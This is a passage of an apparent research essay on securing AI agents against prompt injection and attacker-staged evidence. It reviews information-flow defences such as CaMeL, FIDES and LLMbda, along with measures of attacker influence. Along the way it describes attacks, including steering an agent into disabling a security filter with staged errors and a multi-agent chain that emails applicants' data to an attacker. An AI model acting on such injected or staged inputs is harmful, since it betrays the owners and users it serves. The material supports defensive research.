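Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned steps the program runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering* and don't count it as a breach. But suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to turn off the filter whenever more than 100 requests fail in a minute. The planning model writes that condition into the program, and an attacker sends 101 bad requests. The program follows its plan exactly and turns off the filter, as the attacker wanted. A security policy could block that step, but only if somebody had labelled the count untrusted.

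CaMeL also makes agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 multi-step professional tasks with five models and no security policies. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so the researchers had to add descriptions of each tool's output format.

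Security policies lower task completion further. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports three runs of CaMeL on each of 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for prompt injection. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 without policies and 18 with them. The drop may be larger for work that nobody can plan in advance, which usually includes tracing an unfamiliar server fault. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which CaMeL completed none of a set of open-ended tasks.

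The guarantee covers a single agent, and labels can get lost when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked one CaMeL agent that read a database of job applicants, one that coordinated the work and one that sent messages. The coordinator put a summary containing an attacker's text into its request to the messaging agent. That agent trusted the request as an instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Similarly, Sentry's own AI agent restated an attacker's fix as its own conclusion. A version of CaMeL that carries labels from one agent to the next stopped every attack in the researchers' tests, but lowered task completion by another 3.2 points.

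### FIDES: hiding untrusted fields

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that lets the planning model see trusted results and change its plan as it goes. FIDES labels individual fields of each tool's output, as well as the model's context as a whole. When a tool returns an untrusted field, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the context stays trusted. The model can pass the variable on without reading its contents, for example to send an email's text to a colleague.

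If the plan depends on what the field contains, the model can query an isolated second model and restrict the answer, for example to yes or no. It can also open the variable and read everything, but the context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks important actions from that point on. This handles the complaint about the security check, because once the model has read that email, FIDES labels its choice of tool as untrusted even if the call contains none of the email's words.

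Costa and colleagues prove a narrower formal guarantee, called *explicit secrecy*, which covers secret data that the agent passes on directly but not implicit flows. They considered covering implicit flows too, but say this would amount to forbidding an agent that has read anything secret from using any tool with publicly visible effects.

FIDES was tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

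| Area | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the task completion lost to the checks, but on average it completes 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Its advantage over the ordinary agent with checks rose from 8 to 16 percentage points when both used OpenAI's o1. Many of its failures were by design. For example, some banking tasks required the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the policy blocked payments once the agent had read the file.

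Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted (U) everywhere if any of AgentDojo's attacks wrote text into it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it means the labels track who can write text. The consequence appears in one banking task, where the user asks the agent to change their password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the subject line of an untrusted transaction and showed the agent the amounts and dates, which were labelled T. The agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without reading the subject.

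Costa and colleagues say this is allowed by design because the context stayed trusted throughout. But whoever sends a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider willing to transfer enough money could trigger the password change, and every label would still be correct under the scheme.

### LLMbda: proving that labels keep up with decisions

Garby and colleagues found a gap in how CaMeL tracks decisions. Their example leaks a secret bank balance. The version below has the same structure but concerns integrity, and the number of complaints is untrusted:

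```
quiet = true
turn_off_filter = true
if complaints > 100:
    quiet = false
if quiet:
    turn_off_filter = false
```

Suppose there are 150 complaints. The program sets `quiet` to false, and the tracker labels it U because the assignment depended on an untrusted condition. The program then skips the last line, so `turn_off_filter` stays true. If the tracker changes a variable's label only when the program assigns it a value, `turn_off_filter` also keeps the label T, even though the people who complained determined its value by making the program skip that line.

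Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to rule out such gaps. An LLMbda program can't reassign a variable. If a variable's value depends on a condition, the program must set it to the result of a whole `if` expression, and that result takes on the condition's label whichever branch runs. The agent's conversation with the model can still change, so LLMbda stops any program that tries to add to a trusted conversation from inside an untrusted branch. Otherwise, the absence of a message could carry the same information as the skipped line.

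They then proved a property called *noninterference*. Take two runs that differ only in their untrusted data. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities of each result q in the two runs, as seen by someone who looks only at trusted data. The probabilities may add up to less than 1 because LLMbda stops some runs before they finish. The theorem guarantees that there are numbers ω(q) for which

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

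If every run finishes, this forces μ and ν to be equal, so untrusted data has no effect on trusted results. If the filter always stayed on with one set of complaints and always went off with another, ω would have to be 1 for both results, which adds up to 2, so no LLMbda program can produce that outcome and still label it trusted. Complaints can still affect whether the program finishes. The difference between μ and ν can be no larger than the average of the two runs' chances of not finishing. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

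An agent written in LLMbda completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. It did this partly through endorsement, which means deliberately treating some untrusted data as trusted. Without endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. The tracking worked, but the user's request let anyone who could edit the file decide the payment.

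The theorem takes the initial label on each piece of data as given. If the server's error count is initially labeled trusted, an attacker can change trusted data by sending bad requests, and noninterference does not limit the effects of that change.

### Removing a source to see what changes

NeuroTaint, from Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, examines the record of an agent's run after it has finished. It looks for three kinds of influence from an untrusted source on a sensitive action:

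- *Explicit content*: the source's text appears in the action, perhaps reworded.
- *Implicit control*: the source changed which action the agent took or how, but its text doesn't appear there.
- *Later reuse*: the agent stored something from the source and acted on it in another session.

To detect implicit control, NeuroTaint replaces the source with something neutral, such as a note that a search found nothing, and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the action. This comes closer to testing causation than matching text does, but it relies on the model's prediction because the agent is not actually rerun.

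Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with FIDES on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real influence. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES found 108 and raised 106. A common summary of such results is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of reports that were correct and R is the share of real influences found. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522. On the 40 scenarios of implicit control, NeuroTaint found 37 and FIDES 17.

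The comparison favours NeuroTaint. Its developers built the scenarios around the kinds of influence it looks for. FIDES is designed to block actions, but the test used it as a detector that treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as evidence. FIDES reported nothing on four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect how the researchers connected it. The two systems scored almost the same on InjecAgent, an older set of tests. One of the paper's main examples of implicit control is doubtful because the web address in the agent's call came straight from the poisoned search result.

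NeuroTaint works after the event, so it can help an investigator but can't stop the action. It also tests sources by removing them one at a time. If an attacker floods the shop with errors, the alert, the error log and the traffic chart may all show the flood. With any one of them removed, the other two would still have led the agent to the same action, so each could appear to have had no influence.

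While an agent is running, Agent-Sentry records which earlier results each value in a tool call came from and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. The agent reports this itself, so Sequeira and colleagues don't rely on the reports alone. Agent-Sentry compares the pattern with those of past legitimate runs, then checks sensitive values against a list, and asks a language model about cases that remain unclear. It blocked 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. But it decides which tools to distrust by whether outsiders write the content they return. A count of failed logins comes from the shop's own server, so it would pass as trusted. An agent responding to a staged flood of failed logins would also take much the same steps as one responding to a real fault.

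### Who wrote it, who filled it in and who caused it

A provenance label can identify at least three things about a record: who wrote it, who chose its contents, and who caused it to exist. These are often the same party, as is usually the case with an email, but they differ when an attacker shapes an input without writing it.

| Record | Who wrote it | Who supplied its contents | Who caused it |
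|---|---|---|---|
| An alert about 500 failed logins | Monitoring software | The server, which counted them | The attacker, who failed to log in 500 times |
| An average rating of 3.8 | The shop's software | 50 customers, ten of whom a competitor recruited | Those customers and the competitor |
| A note that errors stopped when the filter went off | The agent | The agent, from accurate error counts | The attacker, who started and stopped the errors |

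Any scheme that labels inputs only by who wrote them gives *the staged alert* the label T. Labeling by who supplied the contents doesn't help, because the server supplied the count, the time and the address. The attacker appears only in the last column, which the server can't fill in because it can't distinguish an attacker's failed login from a forgetful customer's.

Labels do better in *The moved average*. If the shop labels each customer's rating U, the combining rule labels the average U too. But every other product's average is also labeled U, so the label can't help the agent choose between them. Costa and colleagues mention a richer scheme in which a label is the set of people who could have written the data, and combining two labels merges the sets. The average's label would then list all 50 customers. An investigator could use that list to find the ten recruits, but the list would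 be the same whether those ten lowered the average from 4.5 to 3.8 or left it at 4.5.

*The induced memory* tests whether a label lasts. If the agent read untrusted text while the errors were happening, its note should still carry the label U when the agent uses it days later. Kim and colleagues' FLOWSH, a command shell for agents, stores labels with files for this reason, and NeuroTaint stores them with memories. But if the agent read only error counts labeled T, the note is labeled T from the start, and storing the label preserves the mistake. The most persuasive part of the note, that the errors stopped, is also the hardest to label. They stopped because the attacker stopped sending requests, and the only trace of that decision is an accurate count of zero.

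In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers trace agents' behaviour, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it. They point out that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. The note about the filter is a harder case because it is true and seems to support turning the filter off. A complete trace of the agent's run would lead back through the note to the error counts and stop there, because the attacker's decision happened outside the system that keeps the trace.

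Labels work well when the question is who supplied the data. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, built an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Their software gives each DBLP entry a type that the agent's code can't create, and rejects any program that tries to write something else, so the agent can't save a reference it invented. A bogus paper listed in DBLP would still get through, because the label guarantees only that an entry came from DBLP, which is what the owner asked for.

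An operations agent's owner wants an error count to help show whether the shop is working properly. A label showing that the count came from the server confirms that nobody forged it, but doesn't explain why it is high. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a harmful injection differs from a useful change of plan in where the new input came from and how far it changes the task. Checking the size of the change could catch some staged events that pass the source check, since turning off a security filter is a large response to an error count.

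### Labelling the whole channel untrusted

A defender of information-flow control can reply that these failures come from choosing the wrong initial label. If outsiders can affect the error count, the designer can and should label it U, along with the alerts, the ratings, the traffic figures and any note the agent writes after reading them. The combining rule would then carry U through to every decision, and LLMbda's theorem would guarantee that nobody could use the count to change a trusted result. In the banking task, labeling the transaction amounts U would have blocked the password change.

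This reply is correct, and it is enough for some systems. An agent that manages an owner's calendar may rarely need to act on anything a stranger can influence. But an operations agent's job is to respond to what happens on a public website, and strangers cause most of it. If the whole channel were untrusted, the shop's agent could not respond to failed logins by blocking an address, to errors by restarting a checkout, or to rising complaints by reversing a change.

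Costa and colleagues' results give some idea of how much policy checks reduce an agent's performance. They sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent finds along the way. This was true of 5% of the office tasks but about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, where the ordinary agent's performance also fell the most when policy checks were turned on. Nearly all of an operations agent's work depends on what it finds along the way.

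The usual remedy is to ask a person to approve whatever the policy blocks. FLOWSH shows that good tracking can make such requests much rarer. On 17 office tasks, it needed about a sixth as many approvals per completed task as a permissive sandbox that asked whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, though its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. This reduction depends on many actions having no untrusted data behind them, which would seldom be true for the shop's agent. The agent also works overnight, when there may be nobody awake to ask. Even in the daytime, a person may not check carefully. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and become less attentive as the requests pile up.

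A person who looks carefully will see an accurate count marked U, just as they would for a real fault. The U means that an outsider could have influenced the count. It doesn't show how much influence the outsider had or how hard the count would have been to change, so a figure that any visitor can double in a minute gets the same label as one that would take thousands of paid accounts to change.

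## Measuring partial control

A label with more than two values could distinguish such figures, but only if someone first measures how much control an attacker has over each one.

### Influence in bits

Newsome, McCamant and Song (2009) proposed a simple measure in *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence*. Lacombe and Bardin (2025), in *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization*, describe it as the logarithm of the number of values that a variable can take. If an attacker can bring about n different values of a record, the attacker's influence on it is log₂ n bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of values. Here are some figures for the web shop:

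| What the attacker can choose | Possible values | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an alert fires | 2 | 1 bit |
| Which of eight types of alert fires | 8 | 3 bits |
| An error count from 0 to 1,000 | 1,001 | about 10 bits |
| A 32-character name, using 95 symbols | 95³² | about 210 bits |

The measure counts how many different records the attacker can produce, but not what happens as a result. It ranks the name above the alert, which is reasonable in that only the name has room for a message to the agent. But if the shop's agent takes the checkout offline whenever an intrusion alert fires, an attacker can stop sales with 1 bit of influence. The 210 bits of influence over the name achieve nothing if ordinary software only copies it into an archive that nobody reads.

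Influence measured in bits also doesn't depend on how far apart the possible values are. Suppose an attacker controls ten more ratings for the product whose 40 honest ratings average 4.5 stars. The attacker's ratings can add up to any whole number of stars from 10 to 50, so there are 41 possible averages, from 3.8 to 4.6. With 4,000 honest ratings, there are still 41 possible averages, but they all lie between 4.49 and 4.51. The influence is about 5.4 bits in both cases.

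Rounding brings the measure closer to common sense. If the agent sees averages to one decimal place, the attacker can produce nine values (3.2 bits) for the product with 40 honest ratings, but only one (0 bits) for the product with 4,000. This works less well when the honest average is near a rounding boundary, because ten ratings may still change the figure the agent sees.

### Two bugs with forty sizes each

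Lacombe and Bardin wanted to rank software bugs by how useful they are to an attacker, because automatic tools now find bugs faster than people fix them. In December 2024, one such tool listed 1,561 open bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Their method starts from the *domain of control*, which is the set of values that an attacker's inputs can give a variable at a certain point in a program. They then define several kinds of control:

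- *Weak control* means that the attacker can bring about at least two values.
- *Strong control* means that the attacker can bring about every value the variable could hold.
- *Weighted control* gives each value n a weight ω(n) for how dangerous it is, and divides the total weight of the reachable values by the total weight of all values.

An attacker who can choose whether an alert goes off has strong control of it, even though the choice is only 1 bit, whereas one who can set a counter to any of its billion possible values except one has only weak control.

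Lacombe and Bardin's main example is a short program with two bugs. The program takes a message, removes a 40-byte header and copies the rest into a space of 256 bytes. Both bugs make it copy more than the space can hold, an error called a *buffer overflow*. With either bug, the attacker can choose among exactly 40 sizes for the copy.

One bug appears when the message is shorter than 40 bytes. Subtracting the header then gives a negative number, which the computer treats as an enormous positive one. The program tries to copy about 2⁶⁴ bytes and always crashes. The other bug appears when the message is longer than 296 bytes. The program then skips the subtraction and uses a leftover number from memory as the size. The attacker supplied that number at the start of the message, and can use it to write between 1 and 40 bytes past the end of the space. That may be enough to replace the address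 where the program will continue, which would let the attacker take over the program.

Taint tracking marks both sizes as untrusted. Both are under weak control, and the attacker's influence over each is log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits. To separate them, Lacombe and Bardin gave an overflow of x bytes a weight proportional to 1/x, because a short overflow is more likely to hit something useful nearby. On a scale where full control of the size would score 64, the bug that only crashes the program scores 0 and the other scores 5.36.

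Their algorithm, Shrink and Split, finds the reachable values in four steps:

1. It runs the program on an input known to trigger the bug, and collects the conditions that an input must meet to follow the same path.
2. It asks a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, for the smallest and largest reachable values.
3. It asks whether any value between them is unreachable.
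4. If there is one, it splits the range at that value and repeats the process on both parts.

Shrink and Split lists the possible values as ranges, such as 257 to 296. In a test of 251 cases, taint tracking reported control in 24 where the attacker had none. This can happen because taint tracking follows data without working out which values remain possible. For example, if a program continues only when an attacker's number is at least 0 and at most 0, the number is still tainted, but it can only be 0. An untainted variable is definitely outside the attacker's control, but a tainted one may be too. In the 162 cases where the attacker did have control, Shrink and Split narrowed down the possible values, which taint tracking can't do.

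Lacombe and Bardin also rated 15 bugs by hand as having low, medium or high potential for an attacker. Weighted scores agreed with these ratings in all 15 cases, unweighted scores in seven, and the industry's standard severity scores in six of the 12 cases that had one. One bug got an especially misleading unweighted score of 0.97 out of 1 because the attacker could set an address in the program to a great many values. None of those values was a usable address, so the weighted score was 0.

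The same researchers chose the weights and made the manual ratings, so the perfect agreement suggests only that weights can express an expert's judgement, not that the judgement is right. Better evidence is that the tool exposed a mistake by earlier analysts, who had thought that one bug let an attacker write anywhere in memory. Shrink and Split measured no more control for this bug than for a related one that could only cause a crash, and the code turned out to contain checks that the analysts had missed.

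For the shop's agent, the weights would depend on its responses. Suppose it ignores fewer than 100 errors a minute, restarts the checkout at 100 to 499, and turns off the filter against automated visitors at 500 or more. An attacker who can produce any count from 0 to 99 has 6.6 bits of influence but can't trigger either action, while one who can produce only 0 or 600 has 1 bit and can turn off the filter.

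Adding up weights may be the wrong calculation for an agent, though. If a restart costs the shop $50 and turning off the filter costs it $5,000, a hundred ways to cause a restart add up to the same total as one way to turn off the filter. The attacker needs only one value at a time, so the designer should probably look at the worst reachable value as well as the total.

The set of values an attacker can reach also shows whether they can push a value up, down or both, which a figure in bits doesn't show. Outsiders can usually add errors to the shop's count but can't remove the ones that honest customers cause. If customers cause 40 errors in a minute, an attacker can raise the count to 600 but can't lower it to 10, unless they can keep customers' requests from reaching the server. A low count is therefore harder to fake than a high one.

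### Information added and information lost

An attacker can also harm the agent by making a record less informative. Clarkson and Schneider measure this loss of information separately in *Quantification of Integrity*. They suggest, for example, that a system might reasonably combine trusted and untrusted sensors if the untrusted ones can't corrupt the result too much.

*Contamination* is the amount of information about untrusted inputs that reaches a trusted output. *Suppression* is the amount of information about the correct output that is missing from the actual one. Suppose a program should pass on a trusted value t, and the attacker supplies a value u. If the program outputs t and u side by side, it causes contamination but no suppression, because a reader can still see t. If it scrambles t with random noise, it causes suppression but no contamination. If it scrambles t with u, it causes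 both.

The shop's alarm is a useful case to work through. Suppose it fires in any hour when the checkout is broken or an attacker is sending bad requests. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose that each of these happens in half of all hours, independently of the other. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability p is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit when p is one half. So before looking at the alarm, the agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about the checkout.

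The alarm is silent in a quarter of hours, and the agent then knows that the checkout works. In the other three quarters it fires, and the checkout has a 2/3 chance of being broken, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The suppression is the average uncertainty over all hours, 3/4 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits. Without the attacker it would be 0.

The contamination is how much someone who already knows whether the checkout works can learn about the attacker from the alarm. When the checkout works, they can tell from the alarm whether the attacker is active, which is 1 bit. When it is broken, the alarm fires whether or not the attacker is active, so they learn nothing about the attacker. The contamination is therefore half a bit on average.

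If the attacker sends bad requests all the time, the alarm always fires, so the agent learns nothing about the checkout and suppression rises to the full 1 bit. Contamination falls to 0 because the attacker's behaviour no longer varies and there is nothing to learn about it. A label based only on contamination would therefore mark a useless alarm as clean.

Clarkson and Schneider define the suppression under the attacker's control as the most suppression the attacker can cause minus the least. For this alarm, it is 1 bit. This measure seems a better guide than contamination for an agent that needs to know whether something is really broken.

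But suppression, like influence, doesn't measure the size of an error. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a faulty program should add up ten random values, each 0 or 1, but also adds an eleventh that an attacker may have set. The total is never wrong by more than 1, yet it loses about 0.93 bits of information about the correct total. As the number of random values grows, the loss approaches 1 bit, even though hardly anyone would care about an error of 1 in a count of thousands of votes.

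### Which attacks lead to the same result

*Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) defines *attacker impact* as the set of all attacks that would lead to the same sequence of changes in a program's trusted data. A smaller set means a more powerful attacker, because the attacker can control the result more precisely.

Suppose an attacker can send the shop's server anything from 0 to 1,000 bad requests, which makes 1,001 possible attacks. If the server stores the exact count as trusted data, only one attack produces a count of 437. If it stores only whether the count passed 100, then 101 attacks produce "no" and 900 produce "yes". If it stores nothing that depends on the requests, all 1,001 attacks produce the same result, so the attacker has no control over the trusted data.

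Askarov and Myers use these sets to state a security rule that different attacks should lead to the same trusted changes, except where the designer has deliberately endorsed the attacker's data. They also formalise *checked endorsement*, in which the program accepts untrusted data only if it passes a test. In one example, a service releases new data after an embargo, and the visitor states the time of the request. The program endorses that time only if it is not in the future, so a visitor can't get the data early by giving a later time.

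Another of their examples is a program that lets people change their password if they enter the old one correctly. The program endorses the visitor's guess so that it can compare the guess with the real password. If the guess is wrong, the program adds one to a trusted count of failed attempts. The program passes their security checks and is reasonable for its own purpose. But anyone can raise the trusted count by guessing wrongly, just as anyone can raise the shop's count of failed logins.

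### Graded labels for language models

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels as one way to stop everything an agent computes from becoming untrusted. Each output would carry an estimate of how much information it contains about each labelled input. If the shop's agent wrote a diagnosis after reading 50 records, the diagnosis might carry a high estimate for the error log and a low one for the page name that a single visitor supplied. The paper presents this as an open research direction and does not test it.

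Graded labels could well let agents do more work without asking for approval. But a faint label can make a harmful action look safe. If the agent shuts down the checkout because of an alert, its decision may contain less than 1 bit of information about the attacker, while a harmless summary that repeats the attacker's username contains far more. A policy that blocked only strongly labeled actions would stop the summary and allow the shutdown.

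The paper also suggests measuring cause and effect by removing or altering an input and seeing how the probabilities of the agent's actions change. If the agent turns off the filter in 2% of runs when the error count is normal and in 90% when it is high, the count clearly matters, however few bits it contributes. This measure is closer to what the owner cares about, but it could be slow. Testing each of 50 records with 20 runs would take 1,000 extra runs for a single decision. Like NeuroTaint, this approach can also miss a flood that appears in several records at once, if it removes only one record at a time.

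A third possibility listed in the paper is to study the model's internal workings and build a simpler stand-in for it, through which software could track labels. The labels would be only as reliable as the stand-in.

An average over ordinary inputs can badly understate an attacker's influence, whichever method produces the estimate. Suppose one page name in 10,000 makes the agent choose a different action. A test on ordinary visitors would put the influence of page names close to zero, but an attacker could search for that one name and use it every time. KataGo's weakness was similar; years of practice against itself had not taught it to defend against the ring attack. A graded label for security therefore needs to describe the worst input an attacker could find, which is much harder to measure than the average.

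### Why the numbers are hard to get

Software can do these calculations exactly for small programs. In *Calculating Quantitative Integrity and Security for Imperative Programs*, Chothia, Novakovic and Singh present a way to compute Clarkson and Schneider's measures for programs in a simple language.

The calculation soon becomes difficult. In *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012) study how hard it is to check whether a program leaks more than a given amount of a secret. When all values of the secret are equally likely, one of their measures is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. This is the 2009 influence measure with a secret in place of the attacker's input. Even for programs without loops, checking whether this measure stays within a limit is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for most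 settings of its variables. An efficient method that always worked would prove that P equals NP. Practical tools therefore accept incomplete answers. For example, Lacombe and Bardin's tool follows only one path through a program, so it can miss values that an attacker could reach by another.

An agent adds two complications. First, a language model turns the record into an action, so there is no short list of conditions to give to a solver. Second, the attacker affects the record through the outside world, which the designer may misjudge. The shop's designer might assume that an attacker can send at most 1,000 bad requests a minute, when renting more machines would raise that limit. The designer might also account for requests and ratings but forget that an attacker can slow the site until honest customers complain. Every route the designer overlooks makes the estimated set of reachable values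 too small and the label too reassuring.

Some of what an attacker controls isn't stored anywhere. Lacombe and Bardin point out that an attacker may control how many times a program does something, and that an analyst may have to add a counter to see this. The delay between a settings change and the first error is a similar quantity. If the shop's log has no field for that delay, no label can describe the attacker's control over it.

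*Repeated small influences* are another obstacle. An attacker who controls whether an alert fires in a given minute has 1 bit of influence. Over an eight-hour night, the attacker can choose among 2⁴⁸⁰ patterns of alerts, which is 480 bits, more than twice the influence of the 32-character name. But adding the bits can overstate the total. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a program runs twice on the same untrusted input, with 1 bit of contamination in one run and 2 bits in the other. The total is 2 bits instead of 3 because one of the bits is the same in both runs.

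In a system that learns, the greater danger is underestimating the attacker's influence. Suppose an attacker raises average traffic by 10% a week, and the traffic alarm compares each week only with the week before. A graded label that counted all of the previous week's traffic as honest would put the attacker's share at about 9% every week, but by week eight the attacker would be sending more than half of the traffic. An accurate label for each week's average would have to include the attacker's share of all the earlier weeks, which the shop can't work out from the traffic alone.

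Finally, *the harm depends on what the agent can do*, so the weights in weighted control have to change when the agent's abilities change. If the owner gives the shop's agent a tool for deleting customer accounts, a false alert may become far more dangerous, even though the alert and its source are the same.

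## How an agent should weigh evidence an attacker could have caused

An agent may know how much an attacker could influence a record without knowing whether anyone did, so when an alert arrives, it still has to decide how much to believe it. That decision involves three questions, and a record can pass some and fail others.

*Did the record come from where it appears to come from?* The error reports that Tenet invented and sent to Sentry did not, because no visitor's browser had run into an error and reported it. Signatures and access controls can often answer this question.

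DenyHosts acted on refused logins that had never happened, although the server log was authentic. An agent can often check whether an event happened by reading the record more carefully or comparing it with others.

An event may not have its usual cause. Weckert's phones really were moving slowly, but not because of traffic. The agent has to consider what else could have caused the event, and how likely it is that somebody wanted to cause it.

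### How much an alert proves

Suppose the web shop's checkout has a fault in 1% of hours. An alert fires in 90% of the hours with a fault and in 1% of the hours without one. In 10,000 hours, about 100 will have a fault and 9,900 won't. The alert will fire in about 90 of the hours with a fault and 99 of the hours without one, so the chance that an alert means a real fault is 90/189, or about 48%.

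Now suppose an attacker is active in a share a of all hours, regardless of whether there is a fault, and always triggers the alert when active. By Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how often it would produce the alert, the chance of a real fault becomes

0.01 × [a + 0.9(1 − a)] / {0.01 × [a + 0.9(1 − a)] + 0.99 × [a + 0.01(1 − a)]}.

| Share of hours when the attacker is active | Alerts with a real fault, per 10,000 hours | Alerts without one | Chance that an alert means a real fault |
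|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 2% | 90 | 295 | 23% |
| 20% | 92 | 2,059 | 4% |

The monitoring software works equally well in all three rows. The alert means less because the attacker has given it another common cause.

The absence of an alert is still useful evidence, though. It leaves about a 0.1% chance of a fault in every row, because this attacker can add alerts but can't remove them. If an attacker could also suppress alerts, their absence would be weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

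The value of a is hard to know. The agent could estimate it from the share of hours with an alert, which rises from about 2% in the top row to 22% in the bottom row. But an estimate from past alerts is unreliable if the attacker's behaviour depends on what the agent does.

Suppose the agent responds to alerts by turning off the filter against automated visitors. This costs the shop $1,000 each time, but it prevents a $5,000 loss if the fault is real. Responding is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 20%. If an attacker is active in 2% of hours, the chance is 23%, so the agent should respond. But someone who runs automated visitors wants the filter off, and once they notice that alerts reliably turn it off, they have a reason to trigger more. When they are active in more than about 2.7% of hours, responding costs the shop more than it saves.

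The agent's own policy has then made its estimate out of date. Attackers have a reason to stage alerts when the agent's response is predictable and damaging, but not when they gain nothing from it, as when the agent saves a copy of the logs. An agent should therefore assume a higher value of a when the action it is considering would benefit somebody who could have caused the evidence.

### True reports chosen by an interested party

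An attacker doesn't always have to cause new events. Sometimes it is enough to choose which true ones the agent sees.

Suppose a supplier wants the shop's agent to feature its kettle. A good kettle would please 80% of buyers and a bad one 40%. The agent reads reports from ten buyers, all of whom like the kettle. If the agent picked those buyers at random, this result is (0.8/0.4)¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely with a good kettle as with a bad one, which is very strong evidence that the kettle is good.

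But if the supplier picked the ten from 100 buyers, the reports are almost worthless as evidence, because even a bad kettle would almost certainly have ten happy buyers out of 100. If the supplier had only 12 buyers to pick from, the reports are still strong evidence. The chance of at least ten happy buyers among 12 is about 56% for a good kettle and 0.3% for a bad one, so the evidence favours a good kettle by about 200 to one. The ten reports are identical in all three cases, so to weigh them the agent needs to know who chose them and how many there were to choose from.

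*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) gives conditions under which a sceptical reader can recover the truth from a party that reports only what suits it. Its central idea is that the reader should assume the worst about anything the party could have shown but didn't.

For example, suppose suppliers know their kettles' true quality, from 1 to 5, with each score equally common. They can prove their score or stay silent, but they can't forge a proof. If the agent assumed a silent supplier's kettle was average, a 3, every supplier with a 4 or 5 would prove their score. The silent ones would then average 2, so suppliers with a 3 would prove theirs too, and then those with a 2. Only suppliers with a 1 would stay silent, so the agent would be right to assume a silent supplier had a 1.

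This works only if the agent can verify what it is told and knows both what the supplier wants and what information the supplier has, so that it can notice omissions. It also has to reason about why the supplier chose to show one thing and not another. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the reader lacks this knowledge or sophistication, competition between interested parties is not generally enough to bring out the truth, though it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

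The kettle supplier may meet these conditions, because the agent knows the supplier wants sales and can ask for every rating and treat a refusal as a bad sign. An attacker who stages errors does not meet them, because the agent may not know that anyone is choosing what it sees, and it has no list of the events the attacker decided not to cause. The attacker can also create new true events, whereas the suppliers could only show or hide a quality that was already fixed.

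Assuming the worst about every missing detail would also be unfair to honest people. A customer who writes that checkout is broken without saying which browser they used is probably not hiding anything.

### A second source the attacker can't move

The attacker is active 20% of the time, so the alert alone means only a 4% chance of a fault. An agent with such doubtful evidence would naturally look for more. Suppose the shop also runs a program that makes a test purchase every hour. Like the alert, it signals a problem in 90% of hours with a fault and in 1% of quiet hours, and when no attacker is involved, its mistakes are unrelated to the alert's.

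If the attacker can't affect the test purchase, an alert together with a failed purchase raises the chance of a fault to 80%. An alert with a successful purchase lowers it to less than 0.5%. But if the attacker, when active, can always cause both the alert and the failed purchase, the chance of a fault is still only 4%, the same as with the alert alone.

The agent should check whether one person could have changed both sources at once, not just count how many sources agree. A single flood of requests can change the error log, the traffic chart and the number of complaints together. Completed orders from long-standing customers would be better evidence, because an attacker would find it hard to stop them without actually breaking the checkout. If the flood does break the checkout, the test purchase will correctly fail, but turning off the filter is still the wrong repair because the flood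 caused the fault.

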